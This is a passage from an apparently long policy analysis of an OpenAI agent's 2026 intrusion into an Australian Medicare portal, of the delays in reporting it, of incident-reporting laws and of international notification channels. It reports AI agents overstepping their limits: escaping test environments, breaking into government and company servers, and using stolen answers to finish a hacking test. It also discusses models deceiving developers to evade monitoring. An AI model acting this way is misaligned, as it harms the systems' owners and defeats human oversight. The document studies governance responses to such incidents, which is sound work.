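| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI gives evidence to a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

Many reports date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, an early copy of an Associated Press story, gives 18 July. The Associated Press later corrected the month to June, as the copy in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) notes. The month matters because the Medicare breach happened about three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had some warning of the second breach if it had noticed the first straight away.

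### What the agent reached

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI later told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

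Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The government closed the portal and moved its data to a more secure system.

Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* gives a less reassuring account, listing source code and credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Credentials would be more serious than statistics because someone could use them to enter other systems. OpenAI may have learned about the source code and credentials after it sent the email, but the article is a second-hand summary and the email is a primary document. The full review might settle the point, but the government hasn't released it.

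On 24 September Albanese named three other websites that the agent might have visited, those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said the agent's activity there appeared "entirely normal". But the timeline from the tabled documents shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles was speaking only two days after the technical briefing, so he may not have known this. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

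### Where the 92 days went

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to check it and decide to report it, and the Australian government took nine to pass the news on internally. The split between the first two periods is uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. If OpenAI noticed the breach earlier, it detected it faster but waited longer to tell anyone.

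OpenAI found the breach by searching old records. It began the search after the Hugging Face breach became public on 16 July, and by then half of the 54 days had passed. The review covered billions of test and training runs. In late September or early October, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search.

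Monitoring agents while they work would have shortened this 54-day period most. An alert during the run could have cut it to one or two days, if someone had been responsible for reading it. Australia could also have noticed the breach, but the portal was an old system and nobody there did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email.

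Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. This reason has some merit. A company that sends out warnings after a first look at billions of runs will get some of them wrong, and each false alarm wastes the recipient's time.

But the extra checking achieved fairly little in this case. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Services Australia took only five days after the email to confirm the vulnerability, which it could have done in August.

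In the meantime, anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the time between a flaw being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours (Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Even if his figure is much too low for an obscure statistics website, 29 days is a long time to leave a government server exposed.

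A short warning in mid-August, with the details to follow, would have removed most of this delay. A legal deadline like the one the EU sets for some incidents might have prompted OpenAI to send one. OpenAI could also have told a senior minister in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It's unclear whether Altman knew about the incident, which the security team had recorded at least three weeks earlier.

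OpenAI's email to the government arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, 15 September. The news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies risks from AI.

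The email's wording may have delayed its escalation. OpenAI wrote to report a "security vulnerability", and on the Monday the agency's security chief told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". An agency can usually fix a vulnerability without involving a minister, but a minister should be told when a foreign company's AI agent has entered a government server. The email did describe such an intrusion, so a careful reader could have escalated it immediately.

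A 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found the design of Services Australia's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. The agency agreed to 10 of the auditor's recommendations, but it is unclear whether it had carried them out by September 2026.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable". A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, would have been better than an email to a public inbox. But routing the email instantly would have saved only nine of the 92 days. The choice of inbox accounts for only about the first day and a half of those nine, and a rule that staff must immediately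 escalate any report of an intrusion, including at weekends, would have saved most of the rest.

### OpenAI's apology

Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company now notifies affected parties immediately, even when its information is incomplete, and then sends regular updates. He said it was also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during the training of new models.

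He told the committee that OpenAI had found no further cybersecurity incidents involving Australian websites. Worldwide, it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. OpenAI does not seem to have published a full list of those notices and their dates, which would show whether Australia's wait was typical. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no such incidents involving Australian government websites.

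### The Australian review and planned law

When Albanese announced the breach, he also announced a task force to review the breach and the government's procedures for AI-related cyber incidents. The Signals Directorate began a forensic investigation. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from the resulting rapid review and said it had accepted all of them. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

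The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on developers. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarises a Guardian report, lists six duties under consideration. Developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government of incidents quickly
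- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

The government has not said how long companies would have to report an incident. Those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This makes sense because OpenAI disclosed a breach that Australia might otherwise have missed, and heavy penalties for every disclosed breach would give the next company in that position a reason to keep quiet. Too much protection, though, would weaken the incentive to prevent breaches.

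The review also dealt with the government's own delay, and recommended clearer rules on when agencies must report and escalate incidents.

National AI standards are due by the end of 2026, and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The breach did not prompt the legislation, because Albanese had promised national AI laws for early 2027 before he made the breach public, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* transcript. The aims he listed then included protecting water and energy systems and putting data centres in the right places. The breach probably had more influence on the incident reporting rules.

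#### Criminal liability

In September Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. The Australian Federal Police later told parliament that they had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the agent broke no current law.

The evidence does not establish that no law was broken, since police did not investigate and no court considered the question. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made the formal report itself. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. A prosecutor might well have struggled to prove intent, and a foreign defendant would have added practical difficulties, but the lack of charges partly reflects a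 choice by the Australian government.

The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would then argue about the company's precautions rather than anyone's intent. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has legislated liability on those terms. The government has agreed only to consider the offence.

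By early December Australia had questioned OpenAI and planned new laws, but it does not seem to have taken any compulsory step against the company. Albanese has described the breach's direct effects as minor, which is a fair reason for restraint. His government also wants American AI companies to invest in research and development in Australia. A country hoping for such investment has a reason to be lenient with a foreign developer, even though it receives little of the developer's profit.

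### Whether the US government knew

No public source seems to say whether the US government knew about the Medicare breach, or told Australia about it, before Albanese announced it. Albanese said there had been no notification "at all" until 10 September. Taken literally, that rules out an earlier US warning, but he was complaining about OpenAI and may not have been thinking of contacts between governments.

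American officials may well not have known about the Medicare breach. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it had refused to answer. If it refused after 12 August, its security team had already recorded the Medicare breach. The FTC did not send OpenAI its compulsory demand until almost three weeks after Albanese's announcement.

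This gap in the record limits what the case can show about the home state. If American officials learned of the breach in August and kept it to themselves, that would be fairly strong evidence that they gave little weight to harm abroad. If they first heard of it from Albanese, they more likely said nothing because no law required OpenAI to tell them.

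## Reporting duties and channels between governments

Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI wrote to the agency the agent had affected. A foreign government can also learn of an incident from a developer's report to its regulator, a message passed on by the developer's home government, or an account the developer publishes.

### Four routes and what can block them

A developer that contacts the victim directly warns the people who can repair the damage soonest. But the victim may not tell its government. Services Australia is part of the government, and the news still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A private company has more reason to keep quiet, since customers may leave if it admits to a break-in. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified told their governments.

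Data protection law fills part of this gap. Under the GDPR, an organisation usually has 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to tell its regulator. The duty falls on the organisation that held the data. In the Medicare case, the agency didn't know about the intrusion and apparently lost no personal data, so a law like this would have done little.

A developer can report an incident to a foreign regulator only if the affected country has a suitable one, and will usually report only if the law requires it. The developer also has to work out which country was affected. If its AI agent breaks into a rented server, the developer may be able to identify the cloud company but not the customer renting the server or the customer's country.

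The home government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident and is free to share what it knows. It also needs someone to contact and the will to contact them. A government that gives little weight to harm abroad won't try very hard to warn others. A government may also have better reasons for silence, such as protecting a criminal investigation.

Publication reaches every country at once and doesn't depend on any official. But the developer usually chooses when to publish and how much to reveal. OpenAI gave its public account of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Publishing before the victim has fixed the vulnerability can also do damage.

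All four routes depend on the developer noticing the incident, and automatic monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could be quite different for agents under test, since the study covered commercial services. Sometimes the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did.

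### What the laws require

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) distinguishes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act by who receives the reports. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the leading American models. Their developers report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

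Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no reporting deadline beyond "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice is more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

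California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
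- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
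| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
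| Recipient | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Internal deployment | Unclear for a model not yet on the EU market | Covered, with the same trigger | Covered, with the same trigger | Covered, with the same trigger |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Largely follows California | Exempt from public records requests |
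| Informing another country | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement, but not required | No provision | No known provision | No provision |

Some of the Illinois entries use a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it, so the final wording may differ. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the reporting deadlines. The bill tracker BillTrack50 gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, though large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks.

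The US state laws address internal deployment more explicitly than the EU's act does. A California incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same item for Illinois. Large developers must also send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's act applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Signatories to the code, however, should also manage risks during development.

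None of these laws obliges the recipient to warn another country. California's officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the Illinois bill lists the same recipients. A Californian official who wanted to warn Australia would probably have to go through the federal government, and SB 53 does not oblige federal officials to forward the message. Summaries about internal use are restricted further, to staff with a specific need to know.

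California's law may let developers report one kind of incident to a foreign authority. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours. The law doesn't explicitly require that authority to be American, so a developer might be able to comply by calling the police in the country where people are in danger. No court seems to have considered this reading, and it would not have applied to a break-in at a statistics website.

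The EU's arrangement is somewhat more open, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Australia could ask for such an agreement, but even then it would receive a report only if the AI Office decided to share it.

The Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner if any of these deadlines had covered reports to Australia. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, Illinois's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI's email went out on 10 September, so even California's deadline would have saved two weeks. But these rules would have sent the report to authorities in Illinois, the EU or California. They also could not have made OpenAI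 find the breach sooner, since each deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have required a report

The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the three US state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach under any of them. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the other two use the same definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same question.

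Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual death, injury or massive damage, and the breach caused none of these. Only the fourth kind, deception of the developer, could apply, and Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions.

1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which might count as deception. They might also have simply used every means available to solve the task, without hiding anything from OpenAI.
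2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a hacking test, but it concerned tasks in a closed environment, and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met.
3. The incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because limited financial damage and no injuries are a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

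The third condition may be easier to meet than they suggest. The conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under SB 53 includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach looks like both, though on a much smaller scale than the act was written for. A regulator could reasonably argue that the breach showed such an attack was more likely than people had thought, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite. A reporting duty isn't much use if the regulator has to win that argument first.

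The Medicare breach would be a weaker case for a mandatory report. The agent got around a website's restrictions, but there's no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. For the same reason, Anthropic's stray visa applications probably wouldn't require a report.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that developers often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until someone has investigated it, so the law makes reporting depend on information that the reports were supposed to produce. They suggest requiring brief reports for a wider range of events, covering unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures. An agency could adjust the list over time and investigate when it needed more detail.

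In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that no current policy for managing frontier AI risks would have required OpenAI to notify the public or even a government. She blamed a focus on release dates. Governments test models before public release but give less attention to what developers do with their best models internally. Toner proposed running the pre-release tests regularly, perhaps quarterly, on the most capable models inside each company. Her longer-term suggestions include resident examiners like those who work inside large banks.

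Her claim about existing policy may be slightly overstated. OpenAI had signed the EU's code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and one of the two models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to the public. The AI Office could perhaps have asked for a report on that basis, although OpenAI might have replied that the breach did not do the kind of serious harm that the act's definition requires. Even if OpenAI had reported to Brussels, the report would have been confidential, so neither the public nor the US government would have learned of the breach from it.

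The emphasis on harm after release goes back to the laws' origins. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended incident reporting to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and the findings in SB 53 describe the purpose of reporting in nearly the same words. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a much wider trigger with a 24-hour deadline. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that it didn't threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. But Ortega limited the proposal to publicly deployed systems, so it would not have clearly covered either breach.

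Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found the same dependence on harm in the EU's act and SB 53. They designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted an international response, two an alert and three no action. They also proposed that a developer's loss of control over a model should trigger immediate escalation, even if no one had been harmed. Their exercise is useful for finding gaps, but they tested their own criteria on cases they had picked, so it can't show how many real incidents the existing laws would miss.

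### Reporting duties in twenty other jurisdictions

Like Australia, most countries have no leading AI developer of their own. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in 19 such countries and the EU in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They included France and Canada because they judged Mistral's and Cohere's models to be below the frontier.

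Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in each jurisdiction. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and an outside expert checked the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country without a rule from one nobody has examined. For reporting, they looked for duties to notify someone after serious harm, using the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

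Of the 105 records on incident reporting, 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 were confirmed absences of such a provision. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting provision: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only duties from EU law, so half of the jurisdictions had no provision of their own.

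A working duty, according to Schwab and colleagues, needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Few of the 27 provisions had all of these:

- Only six set a deadline in hours or days. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, asks for reports within six hours.
- 19 set no consequence for failing to report.
- Only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third was a Brazilian rule about AI in the courts.
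- None created a binding duty to report a near miss.

Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to report serious AI incidents. Australia had two provisions on reporting, and the one that mentioned developers was only guidance. No AI-specific rule there therefore seems to have required OpenAI to email Services Australia.

Eight provisions used an existing channel for reporting something else, such as financial crime or cyberattacks. South Korea has a binding AI law, but its duty to report AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Reusing a channel is quick because the regulator already knows the companies. But the channel keeps its original reporting criteria, so companies may never report an AI incident that causes no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment.

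The survey leaves out defence and national security, and its search for duties triggered by serious harm could miss other cyber or data laws that apply to AI incidents. It is also a draft, and much of its data was extracted with help from AI. Even so, its main finding agrees with a separate assessment of 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Fewer than 30% of those countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

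Schwab and colleagues' results show that India, South Korea and others had at least issued guidance on AI incident reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework* therefore overstates the gap when it says that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction beyond the EU and California required or even encouraged such reporting. Such guidance still gives a foreign developer little reason to report.

### Existing channels between governments

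Even if a developer has no duty to report to a foreign government, its home government can pass on a warning. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Albanese had made the Medicare breach public the day before. The channel is part of a wider dialogue on AI, and the two governments planned another exchange by November.

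Neither government seems to have published what counts as an incident, who receives a message or how quickly the other side should reply. There is no public sign that either has used the channel, although both would have reasons to keep a real warning secret. The channel connects the two countries where most frontier developers are based, which could be valuable in a crisis. Australia and other host states would learn of a warning through it only if one of the two governments passed it on.

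The national AI institutes have a network with wider membership, which governments founded in 2024 and which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Australia, and they work together mainly on methods for testing models. The institutes have staff who could understand a technical report, and some test unreleased models. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its test runs.

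The network doesn't seem to have a public rule requiring members to tell one another about incidents. The Medicare case suggests that informal contact is not enough, because Australia's institute learned of the breach from its own government. Other institutes may not have known about it. Even with better information, most institutes could only pass on a warning. Eleven jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

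To make reports from different countries comparable, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A shared form would help, because Sidhu and colleagues found that incompatible definitions make it harder to compare incidents and learn from them.

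The OECD framework is voluntary and has no arrangement for sending reports to anyone. It defines an incident as an event that has already caused harm, so officials might not record a break-in that did little damage. The OECD monitors incidents mainly through news reports, so it would have learned of the Medicare breach when Albanese held his press conference.

### Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease

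Governments have already agreed to warn each other about some dangers that cross borders. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms because of fallout from Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which works as follows:

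1. The country where an accident happens judges whether radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in amounts that could matter for safety in another country.
2. If so, it tells the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it must also notify. The message gives the nature, time and exact place of the accident.
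3. The IAEA passes the information to other countries and international organisations.
4. The country where the accident happened follows up with details of the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. It keeps these up to date.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires each member country and the IAEA to have a contact point who can be reached at all hours. It sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident and no penalty for failing to report one. Governments can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

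The main weakness is that the country responsible decides whether the duty to report applies. In April 2011, South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before the operator of the damaged Fukushima plant released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source.

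The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005, are more precise. The revision was partly a response to China's slow reporting of the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003.

1. Local health workers report unusual outbreaks, and national officials assess urgent ones within 48 hours.
2. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification, even for a single case. For other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers are enough to require notification.
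3. The country notifies the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.
4. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports. It asks the country concerned to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.
5. The WHO passes on what other countries need to protect themselves. If a country won't cooperate, the WHO can share the unofficial information when the danger justifies it.

Governments have missed these deadlines too. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The regulations have no penalty for missing a deadline. A country may also suffer for reporting promptly. After South Africa alerted the WHO to the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern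 Africa within days.

Both treaties place their duties on governments. A government usually hears about a nuclear accident or an outbreak from plants and hospitals that already report to it, but the US government may have known nothing about the Medicare breach. A similar treaty on AI would therefore need national laws requiring developers to report to their home government, which could otherwise comply with the treaty and still have nothing to pass on.

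Two features of the health regulations would suit AI particularly well. One is the short list of diseases that always require notification, which Gomez and colleagues used as the model for their immediate triggers. If a similar list for AI included any break-in by an agent outside its developer's control, officials would not have to argue about catastrophic risk. The other is the WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports, since a victim or an outside researcher may notice an AI incident before the developer admits it. But an AI incident can be much harder to detect independently than a cloud of ruthenium, especially if the developer holds the only logs.

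### Objections to sharing

A report about a break-in can help someone repeat it, though withholding the details would not have made the Medicare portal any safer. The risk grows with each government that receives the details, because many governments have hacking units that could use an unrepaired vulnerability. American officials have particular reason to worry about sending them to China, where companies must report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. The usual solution is to give the owner of the affected system all the details and other governments only a general warning until the owner has made repairs.

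Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle at the start. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, which a developer can usually provide without explaining how it trains its models. Trade secrets become a bigger obstacle when officials want the kind of information that Arnold and Llerena say is missing about the Hugging Face breach, such as how strong the closed test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how the models differed from public ones. Competitors would like to know some of this too. Confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk of a leak, but the risk grows as more governments hold the information.

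The objection about intelligence is harder to answer. A home government may learn of an incident through surveillance, and a warning could reveal how. The incident may also involve a military model. Officials can sometimes pass on the bare facts without the source, or ask the developer to contact the victim itself. They will not always be willing, so a treaty would probably need an exception like the one for nuclear weapons. A broad exception could exempt some of the most capable models from the reporting duty, because they may do military or intelligence work.

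Fear of penalties can discourage companies from looking for incidents as well as reporting them, because the duty to report usually begins when a company discovers an incident. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that companies may skip or weaken risk assessments if the findings create new duties. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that companies gain less by avoiding such findings. OpenAI did search its old test runs after the Hugging Face breach, at considerable expense, but it was under intense public pressure.

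Australia's planned protection for companies that report on time could reduce this fear. Indian guidelines go further and propose a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty. Aviation investigators also aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The protection could cover reporting without excusing the original failure. A developer that had taken no precautions would still face a penalty for the break-in, and a larger one if it had hidden the incident. This arrangement could be weaker across borders, because an Australian promise of leniency does not bind a prosecutor in California or a private plaintiff elsewhere.

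## What a host state can enforce on its own

A host state that learns of an incident still needs a way to make the developer change its behaviour. Among the hosts of American developers, the European Union probably has the strongest legal powers. It isn't a state, but its members share one market, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for all of them.

### The Commission's powers

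Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had three powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information. The request must give a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
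2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with the act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

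A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for a developer that ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those failures, but the official text does not.) The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

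A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The representative keeps copies of the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. This gives officials a contact inside the EU, but the fines fall on the developer, and the representative may own very little.

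Brazil's dispute with the social network X shows why a local representative matters. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 while resisting court orders to block user accounts. A Supreme Court judge then had the whole platform blocked until X paid its fines and named a legal representative. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another company that Elon Musk controls. X complied, and the block ended in less than six weeks.

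### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

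The EU took a compulsory step within 41 days of Hugging Face's disclosure, about seven weeks before the FTC did. But the Commission's questions were general, and it may have planned them before the breach, because its powers were due to start in August anyway.

The news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks by their systems (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission convened its scientific panel the same day to discuss models escaping control. Constantin (*AI must remain under human direction*, 2026) cited a Euronews report that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office sent formal requests after finding these insufficient.

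It's unclear whether the October reports described new requests or the ones from August. The topics were the same, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, mentioned only two rounds to Portuguese journalists in November. The second round went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

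The FTC's demand came 90 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the November questions came 113 days after it. If those questions were the first about particular incidents, the home state was faster by this measure.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report one of these incidents, in which its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

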